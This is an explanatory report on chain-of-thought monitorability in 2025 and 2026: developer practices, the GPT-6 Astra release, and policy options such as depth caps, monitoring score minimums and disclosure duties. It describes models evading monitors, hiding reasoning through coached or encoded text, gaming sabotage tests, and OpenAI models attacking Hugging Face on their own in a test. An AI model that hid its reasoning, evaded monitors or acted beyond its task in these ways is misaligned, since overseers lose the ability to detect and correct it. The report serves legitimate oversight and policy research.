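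## Whether AI developers have kept models' reasoning readable, 2025 to 2026

Without lock-in, models' reasoning stays readable only as long as AI developers keep choosing to make it so. In July 2025, 41 researchers, many of them from competing companies, asked developers to consider how their decisions affect readability. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was harder to monitor than earlier models. By the end of November, OpenAI's leaders were calling for limits on AI development, partly because they expected monitoring to get even harder.

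### What the 2025 paper asked for

Monitoring a model's written reasoning was still new. Stanford AI Lab dates the first demonstration to November 2023, when researchers monitored AutoGPT, an early program that used a language model to carry out tasks on its own. Their monitor caught unsafe code better when it could read the program's written "thoughts". Few people followed this up until OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024. Companies began using such monitors on deployed systems in 2026.

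Korbak and colleagues thought developers could lose the ability to read models' reasoning in several ways. More reinforcement learning might make the text drift away from ordinary English. Rewarding the text itself, such as for being short or inoffensive, might make it a poorer guide to how the model reached its decision. Even rewarding only the final answer could affect the reasoning, because some of the same weights produce both. A new architecture might let a model reason at length without writing anything down.

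"Chain of Thought Monitorability" recommended that companies develop tests of how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, publish the results in system cards (the reports that developers issue with new models), and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. This resembled the assessment duty for chemical plants, except that no regulator would enforce it. A company could still adopt an architecture without readable reasoning if it considered the loss of monitorability and documented its decision. It could also accept a small loss if training the reasoning directly made the model behave much better. The paper cautioned that a firm commitment to preserve written reasoning in its current form might rule out more effective safety methods.

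### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI's main precaution has been to avoid rewarding or penalising the chain of thought during training. If users could see the whole chain, the company would come under pressure to train it to look presentable. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives this as the main reason OpenAI hid the chain, and preventing competitors from copying the models as a secondary one. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, so he has an interest in that ranking, but Korbak and colleagues described the same pressure. They made no recommendation on showing the chain to users.

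Developers have sometimes failed to keep models' chains of thought out of grading. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several other models. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about releasing those models. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a similar error in training Claude Mythos Preview.

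In its 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind suggested that a monitor reading a model's explicit reasoning could be a first safeguard against deceptive models, and that others might be needed once models could reason in ways people cannot monitor.

Some developers of open-weight models have deliberately trained their models' reasoning text. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* describes a model whose developers heavily rewarded its chain of thought and found that it wrote longer text, which raised its score. A company that doesn't train the chain of thought therefore competes with others that never adopted this precaution.

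### A reassuring test in March 2026

A model's written reasoning is better evidence if the model cannot easily change it on request. OpenAI and university researchers measured how well models can do this, which they call "controllability", on more than 14,000 tasks with instructions about the reasoning, such as not using the word "chromosome" while working through a genetics question.

OpenAI found that none of the current leading models followed instructions about how to write their reasoning more than 15.4% of the time. One older model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 36.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. In one case GPT-5.2, told to avoid the term "XOR", wrote it several times, noted the mistake and then used it four more times. Models controlled their final answers much better.

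Further reinforcement learning cut models' scores for controlling their written reasoning by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI called the low scores good news because they suggested that the training that made models better at reasoning also left them less able to disguise it.

### What OpenAI confirmed about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology publication, reported that Astra used recurrent depth, citing an unnamed person familiar with its development. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, said that if this was true it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Greenblatt and Pachocki had both signed the 2025 paper. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people who had written the warning together were now arguing about whether it applied.

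Pachocki replied on X that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra could at most halve the number of notes a long problem requires, and would still have to write down much of its reasoning on hard tasks. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) notes that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited looping to keep the reasoning readable.

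| Claim about Astra | Basis for it |
|---|---|
| It runs some layers more than once | The Information's unnamed source. Pachocki did not deny it |
| Its depth is at most twice GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement. OpenAI has not published the depth of either model |
| It is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor | OpenAI's own tests |
| Looping made it harder to monitor | Critics' suspicion, which OpenAI has not confirmed |

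OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and acknowledged the decline in readability in its *Safety overview* (2026). Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it wrote there. On chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 16.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors in tests that instructed it to avoid detection, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was better at this in some tests, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

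OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned, meaning that it more often acted as its developers intended. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but if some of the flags came from monitors that read the chain of thought, a model could also receive fewer flags by writing less incriminating text there, without behaving any better.

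In an independent test, Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without writing out its reasoning were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable solved 20% of the tasks this way, Astra would solve about 68%.

### The fear of a precedent

Several critics worried less about Astra than about the models that would follow it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Three successive doublings would give a model eight times the depth, even if no single step looked much worse than the last.

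Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, said that if the report was right, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. The 2025 paper had set no such limit, and OpenAI followed the paper's recommendations by testing monitorability and publishing an unfavourable result. Outsiders cannot tell how much that result affected the decision to release the model.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, gave an example of what investigators lose when they can't read models' reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own during a test, and reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

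On 6 September, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki conceded that OpenAI's ability to rely on the chain of thought was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining (the first stage of training, on a large body of text) lets them solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. He did not cite model architecture as a reason.

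### The dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had signed the 2025 paper, and Korbak and Balesni were its lead authors. Understanding AI reports that they gave different reasons for their dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI had objected, only verbally, to his communications with METR, the research organisation it had invited to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had complained that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing company secrets.

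Wang said the only reason OpenAI gave was access to an executive's email. Wang said the company had granted that access for recruiting and its IT staff had not acted on a request to remove it. Wang told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that its investigation had confirmed the three mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies. After they disputed this in an open letter, the company's research leaders accused them of a "significant breach of trust" and said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

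The researchers had been pressing inside OpenAI for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitoring, and they connect their dismissal to that work. In their letter, they argued that companies relying on monitorability for safety should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further. They also denied rumours that they had tipped off The Information.

The public evidence does not settle the dispute. Both accounts could be partly right, since a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Understanding AI notes that the remaining staff cannot tell which account is true either, and may soon have to decide whether to raise concerns themselves. Their willingness to do so matters because employees can learn about a change in architecture long before outsiders do.

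### OpenAI's study of the causes

On 10 November OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a paper on why monitorability was falling. Korbak was a co-author and Pachocki a senior author. The paper covers two indirect measures of monitorability. The first is how well a model reasons when it has to answer without a written chain of thought, since a model that can do this has less need to write its reasoning down. The second is controllability, which the March tests also measured. A model that scores high on it may be able to change what it writes in its reasoning.

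The researchers examined models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to Inc. Russia, and linked each proxy to two causes. Models that had learned to predict text better in pretraining also reasoned better without a chain of thought, and some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could both raise controllability.

The finding on trial and reward seems to contradict the March result. Differences in training may explain this. The March result concerned rewards for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Newer models also train on long tasks in which they write to people and other programs, and graders judge those messages. A model that learns to adjust its messages may also learn to adjust its reasoning.

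The study also complicates what Pachocki told critics in September, that monitoring would get harder for reasons that did not depend on changes of architecture. OpenAI now listed some architectural changes among the causes. It did not identify looping as the reason for Astra's decline. Still, a ban on looping would leave the other three causes in place, and better pretraining is the hardest of them to give up because it is a main source of AI progress.

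OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but concludes that models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. One reason to be cautious about this conclusion is that, in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor.

### How much a clean chain proves

All these measurements are of text that may not accurately record the model's reasoning. The hint experiments showed that models often leave out what influenced them. Korbak and colleagues also raised the possibility that a model could use ordinary words with meanings people cannot decode, though they thought this unlikely in current models because those models were trained on human writing.

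In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI replies that a monitor does not need a faithful record of the model's reasoning for most practical purposes. It only needs to identify particular things about the model's behavior, such as whether an action will cause harm, and a record that leaves out the model's motive may still show this.

A model's written reasoning is persuasive evidence when it contains something suspicious, but much weaker evidence when it looks clean. Korbak and colleagues warned that if a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety. Suppose a model attempts sabotage in one task out of 1,000 and a monitor catches 80% of the attempts. In a million tasks, the monitor misses 200 attempts. If the model's reasoning becomes harder to read and the monitor catches only 40%, it misses 600. The company then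 sees half as many alarms and might conclude that the model has improved.

Some of the loss may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar also applied their extra training to models whose chains of thought had not been degraded, and monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses from those chains. *Astra is hard to monitor* is more pessimistic, arguing that monitoring the chain of thought will probably never be easier than it is now and that OpenAI has no promising backup. OpenAI is working on monitors that read a model's internal numbers directly.

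### The proposals of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months to examine, among other things, whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says they will have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

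Six days later, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed common limits on AI development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for a sample of its internal code. The third column converts them into the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming the usual natural logarithm.

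| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of written reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | New results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further capabilities that he cannot predict |

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on a first limit to AI development and promise not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. He gave a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as an example, which suggests that he does not expect chain of thought to remain an adequate safeguard, though he still hopes to improve it. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI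 chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Altman endorsed the plan.

The measure has technical problems, some of which Pachocki listed himself. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 240 on the same page. If one divides the page into 300 tokens and the other into 400, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.60, and only the second falls below a minimum of 0.70.

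Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If that also holds for the leading closed models, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

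A cap on how low a model's perplexity can go could help keep reasoning readable. Companies could still improve their models by having them write longer chains of thought, which does not lower perplexity, but not through better pretraining, which OpenAI links to reasoning without a chain. The cap would not protect against an architecture that did more hidden reasoning at the same perplexity.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Business Standard reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued the same day for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. They reportedly suggested monitorability as one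 measure for deciding when developers need more safeguards.

Anthropic's measures apply only to itself, and OpenAI's proposals depend on standards that nobody has written. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reported that no other developer had published comparable perplexity figures when Pachocki made his proposal. It was also unclear whether Anthropic or the makers of open-weight models would accept a shared cap.

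## Writing a rule that favours readable reasoning: the options worked through

Anyone writing the common standards that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 has to estimate what developers give up by keeping reasoning readable, and decide whether the rule should prescribe a design, prescribe a result or only require an explanation. They then have to work out how to check compliance and how to deal with companies and countries that refuse.

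### What readable reasoning costs

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, 2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to keep its models monitorable, compared with what society gains. It describes a coordination problem in which everyone might be better off if all developers kept readable designs, but each developer fears losing customers to a cheaper competitor.

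Researchers at OpenAI have used "monitorability tax" more narrowly. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper, uses it for the benefits a developer gives up by not training the chain of thought directly. A little of that training made models more capable and better behaved, but too much taught them to hide their intentions. OpenAI later applied the phrase to the extra computing needed to use a small model that reasons at length instead of a larger one. A drafter has to add these burdens together, because a company would bear all of them.

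Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on computing to serve its customers with a model whose reasoning people can read, and a new design that reasons in numbers does the same work for less.

| Saving from the unreadable design | Its yearly computing bill | Yearly cost of staying readable | Readable bill as a multiple of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $80 million | $20 million | 1.25 |
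| 50% | $50 million | $50 million | 2 |
| 80% | $20 million | $80 million | 5 |

If computing makes up half the price customers pay, a competitor that passed on the whole saving could charge 10%, 25% or 40% less. A company with a good reputation might keep its customers against a 10% discount but probably not against a 40% one, in which case a voluntary agreement would collapse.

According to the IAPS report, companies could agree among themselves if the tax is low, a government could legislate if it is higher, and countries would need a treaty if they feared that development would move abroad. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, by one of the report's co-authors, offers a guess that readable designs would lose if the alternative were more than about three times as efficient. In an informal poll of technical AI safety people, the median estimate was that the alternative would be ten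 times as efficient by the time AI reaches general human ability, though the answers varied hugely.

These are guesses about designs that nobody has shown to work at the largest scale. The measured saving from looped transformers is much smaller. *SMELT* reported a saving of 6.8% to 18% of training computation, which means the ordinary design would take 1.07 to 1.22 times as much computation to train, less than the multiple in the first row of the table.

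A rule could also cover only the riskiest work. If a tenth of the company's computing went to agents that act on sensitive systems, and only those had to be readable, the yearly cost would fall to $2 million, $5 million or $8 million. The company would have to maintain two models and know in advance which work was risky, which could be difficult. For example, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test.

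### Three drafts and five imaginary models

Suppose a regulator is considering three rules:

- A cap, which is a design standard. No model may carry out more than 150 layers' worth of computation in a row without putting the result into readable text.
- A minimum score, which is a performance standard. In the regulator's tests, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning must catch at least 75% of planted attempts at sabotage.
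- A duty to publish, which is an assessment duty. The developer must publish its test results, the more readable designs it considered, and its reasons for choosing this one.

Five developers each want to release a model. The ordinary model runs 100 layers once for each token, and the looped model runs its 100 layers twice. The better pretrained model has the ordinary design but learned more from its training text, so it solves many problems while writing out little reasoning. The coached model's developer rewarded it for reasoning that looked harmless to the test's monitor. The number-passing model feeds its internal numbers from each token into the first layer for the next token, so over 1,000 tokens it can do 100,000 layers' worth of computation in a row, whatever it writes.

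| Imaginary model | Longest unreadable computation | Sabotage caught in tests | Sabotage caught in use | Cap | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 layers | 85% | 85% | Passes | Passes |
| Looped | 200 layers | 80% | 80% | Fails | Passes |
| Better pretrained | 100 layers | 50% | 50% | Passes | Fails |
| Coached | 100 layers | 90% | 45% | Passes | Passes |
| Number-passing | 100,000 layers | 30% | 30% | Fails | Fails |

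The cap allows the better pretrained model, which fits more reasoning into the same 100 layers. Lowering the cap to 80 layers would ban that model, but also the ordinary one. The cap does ban the looped model, whose maker would lose the saving in exchange for a five-point gain in monitoring.

The cap would be worse if it counted only the layers that process one token, because the number-passing model would then score 100 and pass. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends a measure that avoids this problem, called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do with no interpretable step. Redwood wants companies to report this number but does not propose a limit on it. It also warns that agents could exchange parts of their internal memory as numbers, which might hide their communication while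 adding little depth.

The minimum score gives the right result for every model except the coached one. In practice, nobody would see the table's 45% figure, because companies don't know how much real sabotage their monitors miss. A model could also pass by chance. With 100 planted attempts, one whose true rate is 70% would reach 75% about one time in six, and a developer who submitted three slightly different versions would have about a 40% chance of getting one through. With 1,000 attempts, the chance for a single version would be less than one in 1,000.

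One strength of the minimum score is that a company could pass by building a better monitor, but the regulator would have to make sure the company used that monitor in practice.

Under the duty to publish, all five models go on sale. The public would learn that monitors catch only half of the better pretrained model's sabotage, and could read the developer's reasons for releasing it anyway. OpenAI similarly published unfavourable results for GPT-6 Astra and released the model. OpenAI has said it will report such results as long as monitoring the chain of thought remains an important layer in its safety strategy, but a legal duty would apply even if that strategy changed.

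AI companies, like companies that build chemical plants, are most likely to change a design before they have built much. Redwood therefore wants reporting to cover internal prototypes that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. It also wants each company to publish which architectures it thinks could reduce monitorability, what evidence would show that they don't, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

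The three rules work better together. A cap could trigger an examination instead of a ban, so the looped model's developer would have to show that monitors still catch 80% of sabotage. The better pretrained model would need a different trigger. Redwood suggests comparing how much a change improves a model's abilities without written reasoning with how much it improves its abilities overall. A model that improved mostly without written reasoning would get a closer look, however many layers it has.

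### Five indicators and an audit

The duty to publish must specify what to publish. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions and propose one indicator for each. If one condition fails, the later ones matter little.

| Condition | Indicator | What the developer would disclose | Audit of the three developers |
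|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning and needs to | Access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders | Partial |
| People can read the text | Naturalness | Average legibility on a scale from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| The text reflects the actual computation | Faithfulness | Scores on several tests, before and after the later stages of training | Partial |
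| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | Detection | Share of harmful acts that get past the monitor | Partial |
| Reading the reasoning helps | Uplift | Detection from actions alone, reasoning alone, and both | Full |

Faithfulness needs several tests because the text can mislead in different ways. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification, which hint tests like Anthropic's can expose. Or the model may need to write something to think, although the words don't describe its thinking. Testers look for this by altering the chain and seeing whether the answers get worse as expected. A model could also hide information in its choice of words. If its performance drops when someone rewords the chain without changing the meaning, the model was relying partly on the exact wording, not just the meaning.

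Davies and Bearman scored 21 candidate indicators from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as how informative each one is and whether an outsider can verify it. About ten researchers commented on the best-scoring ones. Davies and Bearman assigned the scores themselves and call the exact rankings indicative. They included details of the architecture despite that indicator's lower score, because a looped model can still write a chain of thought while relying on it less.

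For the audit, they compared the list with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. All three companies received the same marks. Davies and Bearman conclude that the whole set is feasible, since at least one developer has reported each indicator. That is generous, because developers have only partly reported four of the five. Usually the developer had covered one subject area or method, published in a research paper instead of a system card, or released a summary without the data.

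Even with full marks for uplift, readers can't compare the companies, because they use different tasks and conditions. The list contributes to this problem because Davies and Bearman deliberately let developers choose the tests, partly so that nobody can train a model to pass one fixed test. A regulator could make results easier to compare while limiting that risk by requiring one common test, which outsiders keep secret and replace regularly, alongside whatever tests each company prefers.

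The authors expect publication to make a decline in monitorability embarrassing and to reassure each company that its competitors are making sacrifices too. They concede that Astra's release suggests embarrassment may not be enough.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already endorsed a milder version. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers create standard tests, report the results, and prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal. A company under pressure can always use that last condition to justify an exception.

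### Checking compliance

Inspectors need different evidence to check each draft rule. For the cap, they need the code and, for a looped model, records of how many loops the company runs. For the minimum score, outsiders need to run the tests on the version customers use. Davies and Bearman add that the company should disclose any important difference between the monitor in the test and the one in daily use. The duty to publish is the hardest to check for omissions, because an inspector has to know which designs the company considered.

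OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors would make some of this possible. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. This work could reveal a design that is hard to monitor, but OpenAI chose the assessors, and ITPro describes no assignment to check a limit on architecture.

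Companies have reasons to protect their designs. Anthropic has said it would generally seek to share architectural information with outside evaluators when that information is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but it considers the risk of leaks high. Redwood suggests that a verifier could interview employees and give them a confidential way to report false statements, without seeing the architecture. The company could then publish its model's depth as a multiple of a well-known open-weight model's, such as "twice as deep". This is much less intrusive than an inspection, but it only works if employees are willing to talk. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have made employees less willing, whatever the reason for it.

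### Holdouts at home, abroad and on private computers

A holdout in AI can harm other developers commercially by undercutting them, but it does not endanger their monitoring in the way that an aircraft without a transponder endangers nearby aircraft. A few holdouts are therefore tolerable if the premium is small, but they seriously threaten the rule if it is large.

A government can reach domestic holdouts by law or through its purchases. The IAPS co-author suggests that agencies could refuse to buy models below some level of monitorability. Purchasing rules might work better here than they did for the Clipper chip, because developers often sell the same model to governments and private customers. But a developer facing a large premium could make a special version for the government.

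Any law also has to define which models it covers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI's estimate puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro near or below that threshold. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a developer can also stay under such a threshold by training a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. This loophole matters little for this rule as long as the model writes its reasoning down, since OpenAI found that smaller models that reason for longer are easier to monitor.

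Open-weight models are harder to regulate. A regulator can require a developer to test a model before releasing it, but users can then retrain it or change how it runs. Ansari finds that retraining can remove safeguards inside a model, though a cloud company's own controls may survive. Those controls don't apply when a user runs the model on a private computer.

Ansari rated twenty ways to govern AI systems while they are running, including monitoring the chain of thought. Companies already sell or use the basic technology for fifteen of them, but Ansari judged none adequate against a capable state that wanted to evade it. For states that have agreed to be checked, however, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that verifying rules on AI in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort.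 One scheme, which would not help with countries that refuse to join, would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a shared facility, trusted by both sides, that could check computations without revealing their contents.

### Pachocki's perplexity limit as a rule

Pachocki's proposed limit on perplexity would apply to the better pretrained model, because perplexity falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token. Log-perplexity is the negative of the average natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, and perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity.

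If a model assigned probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 to four correct tokens, its log-perplexity would be about 0.78 and its perplexity about 2.2, meaning it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's figure of 0.99 for GPT-3.5 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, and the 0.70 that Pachocki expects of future models corresponds to 2.0.

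Unlike the three drafts, this limit restricts how much a model may learn in pretraining and does not address how readable its reasoning is. Developers track the measure as they train, so they could stop before crossing the limit. Pachocki chose it because new abilities have appeared unexpectedly as the number fell. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerge below 0.8.

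A limit on perplexity would make companies want a bad test score, when they normally want a good one. A company could choose an evaluation text that its model predicts poorly, so an outsider would have to hold a common text and keep it secret. Measuring the loss per character would correct for companies splitting text into different numbers of tokens, but not for differences in training data. A company that trained on less computer code would score worse on code. Microsoft's AI chief has objected that companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki agrees that comparing them is difficult but expects open companies to find a fair way to do it.

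He also notes that nobody knows the lowest log-perplexity a model could reach, which affects the choice of limit. This floor is above zero because text is never completely predictable. Suppose it is 0.60. Going from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove 13% of the avoidable error, while going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of it. Mint's *Explained* reports his warning that smaller gains will mean larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. Equally spaced limits would therefore allow bigger and bigger jumps in intelligence.

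International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. A usable rule might bar developers from training a model below 0.72 on the common text until an independent tester finds that a new kind of monitor catches 90% of planted sabotage in the best existing models. Both numbers are invented, and companies would argue over them, but without numbers each company could decide for itself that it had reached the milestone.

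### Making the readable design cheaper

Every version of the rule becomes easier to adopt if the premium falls. Developers could lower it with extra training that makes an efficient model's reasoning more readable. Bakker and Anwar say such training should improve the least readable chains as well as the average, preserve the model's useful abilities, and avoid making the model better at manipulating its reasoning. They acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee the last requirement. Their method does not use feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

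*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tested three training methods. Two train a model to imitate a version of itself that has extra guidance to explain how changes to the input affected it. The third uses reinforcement learning, with rewards based on separate AI judges' assessments of the reasoning and the answer. Each method could raise measured monitorability for several models and with several monitors. But the imaginary coached model also learned to look harmless through rewards from a judge of its reasoning. A regulator could distinguish a more monitorable model from one that has only learned to look harmless by using tasks and monitors that played no part in training, but even then not with certainty.

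Korbak and colleagues warned that rewarding only a model's answers could still affect its reasoning, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that it does. One reason is that rewarding an answer also reinforces the reasoning that tended to precede it. Two countermeasures improved both monitorability and task performance, which suggests that part of the trade-off between them is avoidable. A rule that only told developers not to grade the reasoning would not address this problem.

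Training a model to reason more briefly can make its reasoning harder to read. In an experiment described in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, a model had to keep track of coin flips while the training penalised long reasoning, and it began to use abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was thinking about. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes the opposite approach, teaching a model to stop its internal processing early on easy tokens so that more of the reasoning has to appear in the text. The researchers expect this to help but were still looking for collaborators to continue the work.

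### A weak safeguard and a review date

The main objection to any of these rules is that they could entrench a method that doesn't work very well. *Chain of thought is not explainability* argues that written reasoning frequently misrepresents the computation behind an answer and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation. If the law required a good score for readable reasoning, companies would spend their safety budgets on that score and might neglect monitors that read a model's internal numbers, even though those monitors could eventually work better. American reactor rules had a similar effect when they set a temperature limit for a type of fuel tube that some reactors don't use.

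Letting the minimum score count sabotage caught by any method would reduce this risk, because a company with a good internal monitor would pass even if its model wrote no readable reasoning. The cap is harder to defend, because it would keep restricting the architecture after a better monitor had made the restriction unnecessary.

A review date would help with what remains. To avoid the kind of delay NIH had in changing its rules on recombinant DNA, a rule on AI would have to name who decides, what evidence they consider, and what happens if they fail to decide. Davies and Bearman suggest revisiting the priority given to readable reasoning if its uplift shrinks. That is a sensible trigger, but the uplift alone is not enough to decide what to do next, as these illustrative detection rates show.

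| | Monitor sees actions only | Monitor also reads the reasoning | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the rule begins | 50% | 85% | 35 points |
| Later, if the reasoning has become less readable | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| Later, if monitoring of actions has improved | 82% | 87% | 5 points |

The regulator can safely relax the rule if monitors of actions have improved. But if the reasoning has deteriorated, the regulator should look for another safeguard first, because relaxing the rule would reward the companies that let this happen. The reviewers therefore need frequent reports of all the detection rates. Davies and Bearman recommend disclosure every quarter or with each new model. At the recent pace, the leading model would change about seven times between yearly reviews.

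If the rule expired by default, its opponents could end it by delaying the review, but if it continued indefinitely, it could outlast its purpose. One compromise is to extend it one year at a time, and only if the regulator publishes the evidence for keeping it.

The IAPS co-author warns that if such a rule were lifted, developers might rush to apply the computing power they had already built up to the newly permitted designs, and the sudden jump in capability could be worse than a gradual change. This risk left the co-author undecided about the policy, though still inclined to think that readable reasoning is worth trying to preserve. A regulator could reduce the risk by raising the cap in steps, from 150 layers to 200 and then 300, and testing the new models before each increase.
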